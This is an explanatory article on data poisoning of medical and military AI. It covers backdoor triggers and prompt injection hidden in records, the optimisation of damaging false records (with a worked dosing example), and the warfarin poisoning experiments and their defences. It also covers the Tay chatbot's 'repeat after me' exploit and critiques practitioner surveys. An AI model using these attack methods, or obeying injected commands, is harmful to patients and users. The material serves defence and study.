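# Data poisoning of medical and military AI: how serious the risk is and why practitioners fear it

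## What data poisoning is and how it differs from other attacks

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns. An attacker alters existing records or adds false ones, and a model trained on the result then behaves in some way the attacker wanted. Researchers first demonstrated the technique in 2006 on software that generated signatures for computer worms, and then in 2008 on spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Data poisoning causes particular concern in medicine and defence, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone.

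Developers usually train a model, test it and then deploy it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match a large set of examples, such as X-rays with their diagnoses or patient records with the dose each patient turned out to need. To test the model, the developers run it on examples they held back from training and count the errors. If the results satisfy them, they deploy the model, which means using it on new cases. Many organisations keep retraining a deployed model on data collected during use, which gives an attacker repeated chances to tamper with its training data.

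### Three aims of poisoning

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's accuracy across the board, until nobody can rely on it. The simplest method is to swap labels in the training set, for example by labelling photographs of dogs as parrots and photographs of parrots as dogs. This takes many swapped labels, and NIST's catalogue, which calls indiscriminate poisoning "availability poisoning", notes that ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal the attack.

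Targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen cases or topics and leaves the rest accurate. For example, a poisoned model might label one particular dog a parrot but still recognize all other dogs. Cina and colleagues give a commercial example: a company sends large amounts of junk mail that mentions a rival's name, until spam filters learn to associate the name with spam and block the rival's genuine offers. Targeted poisoning barely changes the overall test score, so testing is unlikely to reveal it. Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

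A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, a phrase or an object. In an early demonstration, Gu and colleagues added mislabelled photographs of stop signs with yellow stickers to the training data of a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier still recognised ordinary stop signs, but it classified a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Developers have no reason to put the trigger in their test set, so a backdoored model passes their tests. To use the backdoor, someone still has to get the trigger into the deployed model's input.

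### Attacks that leave the training data alone

Research on evasion attacks also uses stickers on stop signs, so these attacks are easy to confuse with backdoors. An evasion attacker leaves the training alone, studies the finished model or a similar one, and designs a sticker that makes the model misread the sign. The altered sign is called an adversarial example. A backdoor sticker and an evasion sticker would look the same to a driver, but the two attacks require largely different defenses, and even perfectly clean training data does not prevent evasion.

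Prompt injection works on language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text in a single channel, and cannot reliably distinguish the two. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a web page or a medical record, and a model asked to summarise that text may carry out the command. Retrieval poisoning is a related attack. Many language models look up documents before answering, so an attacker who plants a false document in the collection can cause a false answer without changing the model. Removing the document corrects the answers, but it would not repair a model that had already trained on it.

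The line between data poisoning and other attacks is a matter of convention. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides attacks into eleven types and classifies planting documents for a system to retrieve as prompt injection. Someone who takes "poisoning" to mean any bad data anywhere in the system would probably call this poisoning. Surveys that ask people to rank attacks have the same ambiguity.

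Two other attacks require only the ability to send a model questions. In model stealing, the attacker collects enough answers to train a copy. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the copy is often a step toward another attack, since the attacker can freely use it to design adversarial examples. Membership inference is an attack on privacy that tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was included. If the training data came from a study of a rare disease, inclusion alone reveals the person's diagnosis.

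| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker needs to reach | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Training | Training data | Errors everywhere |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Training data | Errors on chosen cases or topics |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Training data, and later an input | Errors whenever the trigger is present |
| Evasion | Deployment | An input | An error on that input |
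| Prompt injection | Deployment | Text that the model takes in | A model that follows the attacker's instructions |
| Retrieval poisoning | Deployment | Documents that the model looks up | False answers on chosen topics |
| Model stealing | Deployment | The model's answers | A working copy |
| Membership inference | Deployment | The model's answers | Knowledge of who was in the training data |

### The attacker's problem as mathematics

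An attacker who can add records still has to decide which records to add. Suppose the clean training set is D and the attacker contributes a set P of false records. The problem is then:

> choose P to maximise W(V, θ′), where θ′ is the value of θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters. L is the loss, the error that training minimizes, commonly the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the recorded values. D ∪ P is the clean and false data combined, and θ′ denotes the parameters the victim gets by training on it. V is a set of clean cases on which the attacker evaluates the attack, and W is the resulting score, which the attacker wants to maximize.

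The optimisation has two levels because the victim sets θ′ by training in the normal way, and the attacker can influence it only through P. The poisoning is indiscriminate if W is the average error over all of V, targeted if W counts only the error on a few chosen patients, and a backdoor if W counts errors on cases to which the attacker has added a trigger.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, showed how to solve this for linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs. Their method starts with copies of real records whose outcomes they have flipped to the opposite end of the scale. It calculates how slightly moving one false record would change the victim's fit, moves the record in the direction that does the most damage, refits the model, and repeats until the damage stops growing. The calculation is exact for linear models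 but doesn't carry over to large neural networks. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, note that the computation required grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and even small networks have millions of them. Attackers of bigger models must use approximations or rules of thumb.

How much this matters depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can access. A "white-box" attacker knows the training data and the model, while a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about either and has to practise on similar data from elsewhere.

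### A small dosing example

An invented example shows how poisoning works. A hospital wants to predict the right dose y of a drug from one measurement x. It has data (x, y) from three genuine patients, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). It fits a straight line through the origin, y = θx, by least squares, which sets the slope θ to the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². The slope is therefore (1 + 4 + 9)/(1 + 4 + 9) = 14/14 = 1, and the line fits all three patients exactly.

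Suppose someone adds one false patient, (4, 0). Then 4 × 0 adds 0 to the top of the fraction, and 4² adds 16 to the bottom. The slope becomes 14/30, about 0.47, so a patient with x = 3 who needs a dose of 3 would be assigned 1.4.

With numbers this small, an attacker can find the most harmful false point by hand. Adding a false point (x, y) changes the slope to (14 + xy)/(14 + x²). If the hospital's software rejects measurements and doses outside the range 0 to 4, the most harmful single point is (4, 0), a corner of the permitted range. Jagielski and colleagues noticed that the most damaging false records in real data also tended to sit near the corners.

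An obvious remedy to try is dropping the point with the largest error and refitting the model. With the slope at 0.47, the errors are about 0.53, 1.07 and 1.6 for the genuine patients and 1.87 for the false one, so this removes the false patient and returns the slope to 1.

But the defence succeeded only narrowly. Had the software accepted measurements up to 6, the attacker could have used (6, 0). The slope would then fall to 14/50 = 0.28, with an error of 1.68 on the false patient and 2.16 on the third genuine patient. Dropping the largest error would remove the genuine patient and keep the false one, and the refitted slope would be 5/41, or about 0.12, which is worse than the 0.28 obtained by doing nothing. Dropping the largest error therefore works partly because the software also limits the range of permitted values.

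### The warfarin experiment

Jagielski and colleagues tested this at full scale in 2018. One of their three datasets covered 5,700 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. The models predicted each patient's weekly dose from demographic details, two genes that affect the response to the drug, and other medication. The researchers used a subset of 1,400 records and attacked four kinds of linear regression. They varied the poison rate, which is the share of the training data the attacker controls, from 4 to 20 per cent in steps of four.

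LASSO is a common form of linear regression that discourages large weights. At a poison rate of 20 per cent, its recommended dose changed by at least 93 per cent for three quarters of patients, by at least 139 per cent for half of them, and by at least 359 per cent for one in ten. (The paper's text sometimes calls these figures averages, but "at least" is correct because its table lists them as quantiles.) At a poison rate of 8 per cent, the dose still changed by at least 75 per cent for half the patients.

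Those numbers are changes in a model's predictions on old records, and no patient received a dose based on them. A clinician would have a fair chance of noticing a weekly dose that had more than doubled. The attacker in the headline results also had full knowledge of the training data and the model, though that knowledge mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers designed the false warfarin records on a substitute dataset and used them against the real one, the poisoned models' errors were 9 per cent higher than before for LASSO and 30 per cent higher for ridge regression, a similar method. The attacker still needs to control a share of the data, and a fifth of a medical dataset is a lot.

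The same paper introduced a defence called TRIM, a systematic version of dropping the worst point. TRIM fits the model to a random subset of the data, measures the error on every record, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits on those, and repeats until the result stops changing. On all three datasets, TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1 per cent of an unpoisoned model's, and it took 0.02 seconds on the health data. Older statistical methods for handling outliers did badly. Huber regression sometimes produced a worse model than using no defence, because the optimised false records were too close to the genuine ones to look like outliers.

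Jagielski and colleagues also proved a guarantee for plain least squares. If the false records number no more than a fifth of the clean ones, the best possible trimmed fit has a squared error at most 1.25 times the unpoisoned model's, on at least four fifths of the clean records. TRIM doesn't always find that fit, for roughly the same reason that (6, 0) caused trouble above, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds and the measured results are better evidence.

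TRIM requires its user to specify how many records are false. Müller and colleagues examined this requirement in 2020, using the same warfarin data and a much weaker attacker. The dataset's 59 contributors supplied an average of 1.7 per cent of it each, so the researchers set the poison rate at 2 per cent, about what one dishonest contributor could supply. Their attacker knows nothing about the model. The attack, Flip, takes records from a substitute dataset, picks those with doses nearest one end of the allowed range, and moves those doses to the other end.

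The typical prediction error rose by 29 per cent across seven kinds of model. The number of patients whose predicted dose fell within 20 per cent of the correct one, the usual standard for an acceptable dose, dropped by about 21 per cent. This effect is much smaller than the 2018 result, but it is more believable that one person could cause it. Flip barely affected Huber regression, which had failed against the optimised attack; its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. A defence that stops a crude attack may therefore be useless against a careful one, and a good result for either an attack or a defence means little unless one knows what it was tested against.

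Müller and colleagues then showed how sensitive TRIM is to a wrong guess of the poison rate. If the guess is too low, false records stay in, and if it is too high, TRIM also removes genuine patients' records, which harms the model too. Their improved version, iTrim, tries a series of guesses and measures the error on the training data for each. The error falls steeply while there are false records left to remove and then levels off, and iTrim takes the point where it levels off as the poison rate. On the poisoned warfarin data, iTrim brought the typical error back to 8.51, against 8.49 for clean data, and the number of acceptable doses returned to normal.

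There has been a good defense against indiscriminate poisoning of simple dosing models since 2020, provided that somebody runs it. We can't assume it works much more widely, because Jagielski and colleagues tested only indiscriminate attacks, and Flip is also indiscriminate. An attacker who wants to harm one small group of patients needs fewer false records and barely changes the overall error. Vassilev and colleagues cite a later impossibility result by Jagielski and others on defending against such attacks.

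### Likelihood and severity

These experiments measured what happens if someone poisons a medical dataset, not how often anyone does. NIST's catalogue defines risk as a combination of the extent to which an event threatens a system and the severity of the outcome, and one can be high when the other is low. Suppose one attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would harm 500 patients, while another has an even chance of happening and would harm one. Each harms half a patient a year on average. A hospital's security officer would probably find the first attack more frightening, but would consider the second more likely.

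Cina and colleagues repeat a claim from interviews published in 2020 that companies fear poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. That could mean companies consider poisoning the most likely attack or the most harmful one.

There is little evidence on how likely poisoning attacks are. Vassilev and colleagues call them "difficult to mount in the real world", because the attacker needs some control over training, and list three documented cases. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour, and someone submitted doctored samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misjudge a family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from data the public sent them. For evasion, by contrast, the same paper cites the face-recognition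 service ID.me, which counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020.

That comparison has limits. Each evasion attempt leaves a trace, but a well-made targeted attack or backdoor is designed to go unnoticed, so the list of known cases could be short even if poisoning were common. Access may also be getting easier. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on, and a respectable medical dataset can have many contributors, as the warfarin dataset did with 59. These arguments support the possibility of poisoning but are not evidence that it is common.

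Severity depends on what the system is for. A mission-critical system is, broadly, one whose failure can kill people or defeat the purpose of the organisation that relies on it. NIST's *mission critical* glossary entry applies the term to national security systems and to any other system holding information whose loss, misuse or unauthorised modification would have a debilitating effect on an agency's mission. IEEE's *Mission Critical*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body, lists loss of life and strategic defeat as the most severe possible consequences. Müller and colleagues count medication dosing among mission-critical uses.

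The US military grades this more finely. Under the Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Function/Component Risk Assessment*, programme staff list the functions that a mission depends on, such as navigation, targeting and fire control, and judge how likely the mission is to fail if somebody corrupts or disables each one. Level I means total mission failure and Level II means serious degradation. Training and reporting functions may count for less. DoD (2024), the Department of Defense's instruction on protecting such functions, requires the level of assurance for critical components to match the system's criticality.

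These grades apply to a function within a system, so the same model can deserve different grades in different places. A dosing model that sets an infusion pump directly is mission-critical under any of these definitions. If the model only suggests a dose to a pharmacist who works out every dose independently, an error has to get past the pharmacist before it reaches a patient. The grade also assumes that the function has already failed. It doesn't measure how hard the training data is to reach, which might be very hard for a Level I targeting system.

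## The 2020 interviews that named poisoning the top threat

The claim that companies fear poisoning most goes back to a small set of interviews by a team at Microsoft. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine learning systems from attack. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees and ten were small or medium-sized. Ten were cybersecurity firms, five were healthcare organisations and four were government bodies. The rest included two banks, a publisher and a food processor. At each organisation, the team interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person.

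The interviewers went through eleven attacks with respondents and asked, "Which attack would affect your org the most?" Respondents could choose only one. The list came from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), an earlier catalogue with the same lead author.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training data | 10 |
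| Model stealing | Copies a model by querying it | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovers private details from a model's answers | 4 |
| Backdoored model | Supplies a model with a hidden behaviour | 4 |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | 2 |
| Physical adversarial examples | Does the same with a real object, such as printed eyewear | 0 |
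| Reprogramming | Makes a model do a task its owner never intended | 0 |
| Data recovery by a provider | Extracts a customer's training data while hosting the model | 0 |
| Supply chain attack | Tampers with a model as the customer downloads it | 0 |
| Software exploits | Attacks the ordinary software around the model | 0 |

### How much ten votes can support

Poisoning received the most votes, about a third of the total. The exact share is uncertain because the votes add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations. The table of sectors also adds up to 29. It lists 23 organisations in security-sensitive fields, while the text gives 22, and it has no row for retail, although the paper quotes "a large retail organization". Perhaps the developer and the security officer at one organisation voted differently, but that wouldn't explain the extra organisation in the sector table. The discrepancy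 barely changes the result, since ten votes are 36 per cent of 28 and 34 per cent of 29, but it suggests that nobody checked the figures very closely.

Poisoning's lead over model stealing is also small. Ten people chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, so the two would have tied if two people had switched. If all 16 had chosen between the two attacks by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would still come up about 45 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the respondents as a random sample, which they weren't. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they included no start-ups and drew mostly on security-sensitive organisations and on the United States and Europe.

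The result depends even more on how the attacks are grouped. The list has a separate entry for backdoors, which Cina and colleagues count as a kind of poisoning. Under their definition, poisoning's total would rise from 10 votes to 14, nearly half. There is some reason to keep the two apart. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* describes the backdoor attacker as a malicious provider, so someone who voted for backdoors may have been worried about a dishonest supplier rather than tampered records. But the 2020 paper's example of a backdoor attack comes from the stop-sign study by Gu and colleagues, in which the attacker did poison the training data.

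Grouping the attacks can also move poisoning down the ranking. The 2019 catalogue classifies model stealing, model inversion and membership inference as attacks on confidentiality, and together they received 13 votes, three more than poisoning. Just below the tally, Kumar and colleagues write that organisations "care most about attacks that can lead to potential breach of privacy". The table doesn't seem to support that claim, since model inversion and membership inference, the two that expose personal data, received seven votes between them. The claim may reflect what people said in the interviews, which a single vote couldn't capture.

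Because each respondent had only one vote, an attack that all of them considered their second-biggest problem would have scored zero. This may be roughly what happened to physical adversarial examples, which "resonated with the respondents" according to the paper but received no votes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this was because the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones. If they are right, the lack of votes is very weak evidence about the threat to armed forces, which do have drones that someone could try to fool by painting a pattern on a vehicle.

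The study names no defence organisation, though one could be among the four government bodies. The votes are not broken down by sector, so the ten for poisoning could include all nine healthcare and government organisations or none of them. The ten cybersecurity firms had a particular reason to choose poisoning, because spam filters and malware scanners learn from material that attackers send them. Two of the three documented cases in NIST's catalogue involved systems of this kind. A hospital model trained on the hospital's own patient records does not normally learn from material sent by attackers.

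Finally, the question asked which attack would affect the organisation most, so a respondent could reasonably choose poisoning while thinking it very unlikely. To assess likelihood, Kumar and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which an independent team tries to break into a system. At the time they knew of only one company, Facebook, that had started a red team for AI. Their respondents therefore had little evidence for judging how likely any of the eleven attacks was.

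### Tay and whether it was poisoned

To explain the vote, Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning caught companies' attention "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". A medium-sized financial technology company, which used machine learning to suggest products to customers, told them it worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay".

The interviews may have strengthened the association. The poisoning entry in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* gives two examples, Tay and the 2018 warfarin experiment. If the interviewers mentioned them, interviewees heard about a famous disaster and a dangerous drug dose just before voting. Other entries also had alarming examples, including noise that makes a normal X-ray look abnormal, so this can't be the whole explanation.

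On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman and was intended to learn from the people who talked to it. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter from a book on the security of language models, describes a design in which users' messages became training data. Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and insulting women. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," the company said in a statement that Ingram (2016) quoted in *Fortune*.

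If that is what happened, Tay fits the definition of poisoning well, because hostile users deliberately added abuse to the training data and the model learned to be abusive. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* told the story this way in 2016. MITRE, a US non-profit, still lists Tay under poisoned training data in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI.

Two bloggers who went through the tweets at the time came to a different conclusion. When a user typed "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would, then posted whatever the user typed next. Davi Ottenheimer looked at tens of thousands of the objectionable tweets and wrote in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that this dictation almost always caused them. Users then took screenshots of only the last step, so that the words seemed to be Tay's own.

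Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the timing in Exploring Possibility Space (2016). People on the message board 4chan had been trying to provoke Tay since about 11 in the morning, but Thomas found no lasting effect from their attempts. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered the "repeat after me" command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. Thomas at first called this poisoning, assuming that the dictated text went into Tay's language system and would come out again in other conversations. Thomas withdrew the claim in an update after searching for examples of such reuse and finding none.

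Tay also posted offensive tweets that users had not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". An *IEEE Spectrum* article reproduced by the AI Incident Database treats this as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. Thomas thought it looked more like an ordinary mistake by a program that builds sentences from a large collection of text and had wrongly combined Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. Microsoft said it had mined Tay's responses from public data, and such data contains many references to Hitler that didn't come from 4chan.

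The dictated tweets, which seem to have been most of the worst ones, were closer to prompt injection, since Tay was following an instruction in a user's message. They were not poisoning, because the model didn't have to change for them to appear and clean training data would not have prevented them. The unprompted tweets may have resulted from poisoning. To find out, we would need to know whether abuse from some users changed Tay's replies to others, and Thomas couldn't check this because he had no access to Tay's code or test results. I would therefore count Tay as a possible case of poisoning, which leaves two firmer entries on NIST's short list of documented cases.

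Removing a leftover command would have stopped users from dictating Tay's posts, but preventing poisoning would have required vetting the data Tay learned from.

The Tay story has nevertheless become a standard example of data poisoning, including in defence. A memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2026), lists Tay first in its section on prominent real-world cases. The same section includes the warfarin study, though that was an experiment on old records.

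### What the organisations worried about more

The 2020 paper's first finding is that organisations still emphasise traditional security. One security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box," meaning fraudulent messages tailored to one person and malicious software on the company's computers. The analyst thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

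Most also lacked the means to defend themselves. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The other three were government bodies, which means that three of the four in the study gave no satisfactory answer. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, apparently by counting those three as lacking tools.)

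Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow already had protection built in. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to handle robustness. So most of those who voted were choosing among attacks they knew little about. Their answers are decent evidence of which attack sounded worst to them, but much weaker evidence of which would hurt them most.

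### How a third of the votes became "the most feared threat"

The paper appeared in February 2020, and by May others were already overstating its result. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) said that most organizations "were clustered around concerns regarding data poisoning attacks." A month later, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a paper comparing poisoning attacks, described the companies as "significantly more afraid of data poisoning" than of other attacks on machine learning. A lead of ten votes to six isn't statistically significant, and the interviewers never asked how afraid anyone was.

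Later papers repeated the finding without describing the sample. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a long technical review, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues called poisoning "the largest concern for ML deployment in industry". In a 2024 article, Cinà and a team with many of the same members went further, citing the interviews as showing that poisoning is "the most feared threat faced today by companies that work with machine learning". A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), had reported the same ranking, so the claim has other support, but the 2024 article cites only the interviews for it.

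Cina and colleagues first posted the article in April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the word "today" was out of date by the time the sentence appeared in print in 2024. The original list of eleven attacks doesn't include prompt injection, so nobody in the interviews could have chosen it.

The 2024 wording also omits that the original question asked respondents to choose among attacks on machine learning. "The most feared threat" sounds like a choice among all the threats a company faces. Across that wider range, Kumar and colleagues found that organisations still emphasised traditional security.

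## Why 139 practitioners did or did not fear poisoning

Kathrin Grosse, Lukas Bieringer and three colleagues followed up the 2020 ranking with a larger survey. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, published online in 2022 and in a journal in 2023, surveyed 139 people who work with AI. Poisoning ranked first again. The researchers also asked people to explain their ratings, which Kumar and colleagues had not done in their single vote, and the explanations are more useful than the ranking.

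### How the survey worked

The researchers began with people they knew, then sent direct messages to members of online groups for machine learning practitioners. They did not pay participants. One of the groups was for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing and defending models against attacks, and its members presumably worry about attacks more than most developers do. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, hadn't come across the topic or thought it irrelevant to their area. Recruiting from the Toolbox group and losing these nine people probably both raised the measured level of concern.

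Eighteen respondents worked in healthcare, the largest group, and 15 worked in IT security. The form's list of industries did not include defence or government. Forty people, or 29 per cent, said they knew about attacks on machine learning, a larger share than in the 2020 interviews.

The form began with a question about the most pressing security challenges, before mentioning any particular attack. The next questions were whether respondents had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems and how likely they thought an attack was in the next 12 months. Respondents then read two-sentence descriptions of attacks, mostly without the technical names. The description of poisoning began: "Altering training data to harm model performance during deployment." Respondents rated each attack on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant" and explained their ratings.

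The researchers included one invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model after training. They wanted to check whether people would call any attack relevant if it sounded bad enough. Some did, but the invented attack scored far below all the real ones.

### A lead that may come from tired respondents

| Attack, in the order shown | Average rating | Explanations from people who found it relevant | Explanations from people who didn't |
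|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 69 | 51 |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 54 | 49 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | not reported | not reported |
| Invented attack | 0.26 | not reported | not reported |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | 45 | 45 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 45 | 40 |

Every respondent saw the attacks in the same order, with poisoning first, and the ratings follow that order except for the invented attack. In an appendix, the researchers write that poisoning's lead passed their statistical test, but they don't report it as a finding because they assume respondents were getting tired. They add that poisoning may actually be the most feared attack. In the main text they are less careful and describe the 2020 ranking as "a finding we confirm".

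Tiredness could lower the later scores by making people skip questions near the end of the form. Each attack's average covers all 139 people, including those who gave no rating, and the researchers seem to have entered missing ratings as negative numbers, which would lower the average. The ratings of the invented attack have an average of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 1.85, which is impossible on a four-point scale starting at 0 or 1.

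The practitioners gave fewer explanations as they went on, from 120 for their ratings of poisoning to 85 for model stealing. Among those who explained their ratings, 58 per cent thought poisoning was relevant, compared with 50 to 53 per cent for evasion, membership inference and model stealing. Poisoning's lead is small enough that it could be chance.

### What people named unprompted

The answers to the opening question don't have this problem, because nobody had yet read about any attack. Seven of the 139 practitioners named poisoning, three named evasion and one named model stealing. These answers are better evidence for the ranking than the ratings are, though seven is a small number.

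Other worries were much more common. The researchers counted 52 mentions of problems with data and 35 of ordinary security, such as controlling who has access to a system or fixing flaws in open-source software. They also counted 20 mentions of organisational difficulties, such as convincing colleagues that a risk exists, and 16 of privacy. One answer could count under several headings. One respondent wrote that traditional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent".

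The researchers remark that people gave these answers even though the question was explicitly about attacks on machine learning. But the printed question covers the "most pressing security challenges" in an organisation's AI "workflows, products or systems", so a stolen password would be a valid answer.

The 52 mentions of data are hard to interpret. Seventeen were as vague as "data security", which might cover poisoning, theft or both. Most of the others concerned leaks, sensitive records such as health data, or the difficulty of sharing data safely, which are mainly worries about confidentiality rather than poisoning.

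### What they had experienced

Twenty-four respondents, or 17.3 per cent, had experienced at least one circumvention. When asked about the most severe one, nine gave no usable detail and six described data breaches. Four described other ordinary attacks, including one by criminals who used the organisation's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Three described evasion and two described poisoning.

One of the two wrote only that somebody had retrained machine learning systems "to provide false outputs". The other described employees of a partner organisation who felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged their work of labelling training data. Deliberately mislabelling data is poisoning, whereas stalling only delays the model. These employees needed no optimisation method or knowledge of the model to poison it, because they already controlled the labels.

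It was often unclear whether there had been an attack. Two of the three evasion reports concerned autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another respondent described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a badly configured filter led to one very common malware family distorting the training data and making a new model worse than the previous one.

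Two of the 139 respondents reported poisoning, but this shouldn't be read as a rate of 1.4 per cent, because some cases may have gone unmentioned. Respondents described only their most severe circumvention, and 17 of the 24 who described one had experienced more than one. About half of all respondents thought an attack in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely, and only 17.2 per cent thought it likely or very likely.

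In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. They traced many of these incidents to failures to follow established security and privacy practices.

### Reasons for and against

| Why poisoning is relevant | Mentions | Why it isn't | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It applies to how we use AI | 10 | Outsiders can't reach our training data | 14 |
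| It would affect safety | 9 | It doesn't apply to how we use AI | 9 |
| It would make the model perform worse | 9 | Nobody would have enough reason to try | 8 |
| It is hard to defend against | 7 | People check our data | 5 |
| A credible attacker exists | 5 | We have some other defence | 5 |
| It would lead to wrong decisions | 4 | It is hard to carry out | 3 |

(Another nine people called poisoning relevant without giving an argument. The seven mentions of "hard to defend" come from the survey's table; its text describes those seven as people who understood the attack.)

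Many of the reasons on the left are about the consequences of poisoning. One respondent wrote that "wrong models imply wrong decisions", and others mentioned financial loss or bias. The reasons on the right are mostly about whether anyone could or would poison the data. The two groups therefore disagree less than it appears from their ratings, because one is often rating severity and the other likelihood. A person could believe both that poisoning would be terrible and that nobody can get at their data, but would have to give a single rating.

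Some respondents did argue that an attack was likely, and two had in mind a specific way for hostile data to get in. One used AI for security and thought tampering with the training data was among the best ways for attackers to evade the system. The other pointed out that many users shared the data.

A respondent with medical data took the opposite view. The company collected its training data in clinical studies it ran itself, so interference with the collection seemed very unlikely. This is a good reason not to fear strangers on the internet, but a weaker one for trusting people involved in the study. The saboteurs in the labelling case were also authorised to handle the data, and a hospital has to consider the same risk from its own staff.

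Misunderstandings may have lowered the score for evasion. In five replies, practitioners dismissed evasion by mistakenly citing the training data, for example by saying it was usually of high quality. Six people who found evasion relevant considered it an ordinary fault in the model rather than a security problem.

### Who worried most

People who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about all the real attacks. They rated poisoning 2.88 on average, against 2.17 for everyone else, and evasion 2.65, against 1.73. Poisoning's lead over evasion was therefore smaller among those who said they knew about attacks (0.23 points) than among everyone else (0.44). The researchers can't tell whether knowledge causes concern or concern leads people to learn more.

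Practitioners who expected an attack within the next year were also more likely to be concerned about both poisoning and evasion. Having experienced a circumvention did not predict concern, and neither did having a technical job. The fear seems to depend more on what people have learned and what they expect than on what has happened to them. However, only 24 people reported a circumvention, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect of experience.

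Respondents in IT security rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference significantly higher than other respondents did. They also rated poisoning higher on average (3.0 against 2.3), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06, where the usual threshold is 0.05).

The researchers reasoned that people who handle sensitive records might worry more about membership inference, so they compared the 18 healthcare respondents with everyone else on that attack alone. They found no significant difference (p = 0.7) and warned that the sample might have been too small to show one. They published no comparison of how the two groups rated poisoning, so the survey provides no evidence for or against the idea that medical practitioners fear poisoning more than others do.

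### How much training data an outsider could alter

The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders had no access to the data. The next survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), asked 271 practitioners about such access between April and July 2023. Of these, 15.5 per cent worked in healthcare. Only 6.6 per cent of respondents said that a third party could access their training data, and 71.6 per cent said that it was not accessible. The share whose data a third party could poison may be even lower than 6.6 per cent, because the question didn't distinguish between reading the data and changing it.

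Of the respondents, 34.6 per cent had systems that met the basic conditions for black-box evasion. An outsider could therefore attempt evasion on about five times as many of these systems as they could try to poison directly. The conditions for a backdoor were even less common than those for direct poisoning, since only 4.7 per cent of respondents allowed access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs.

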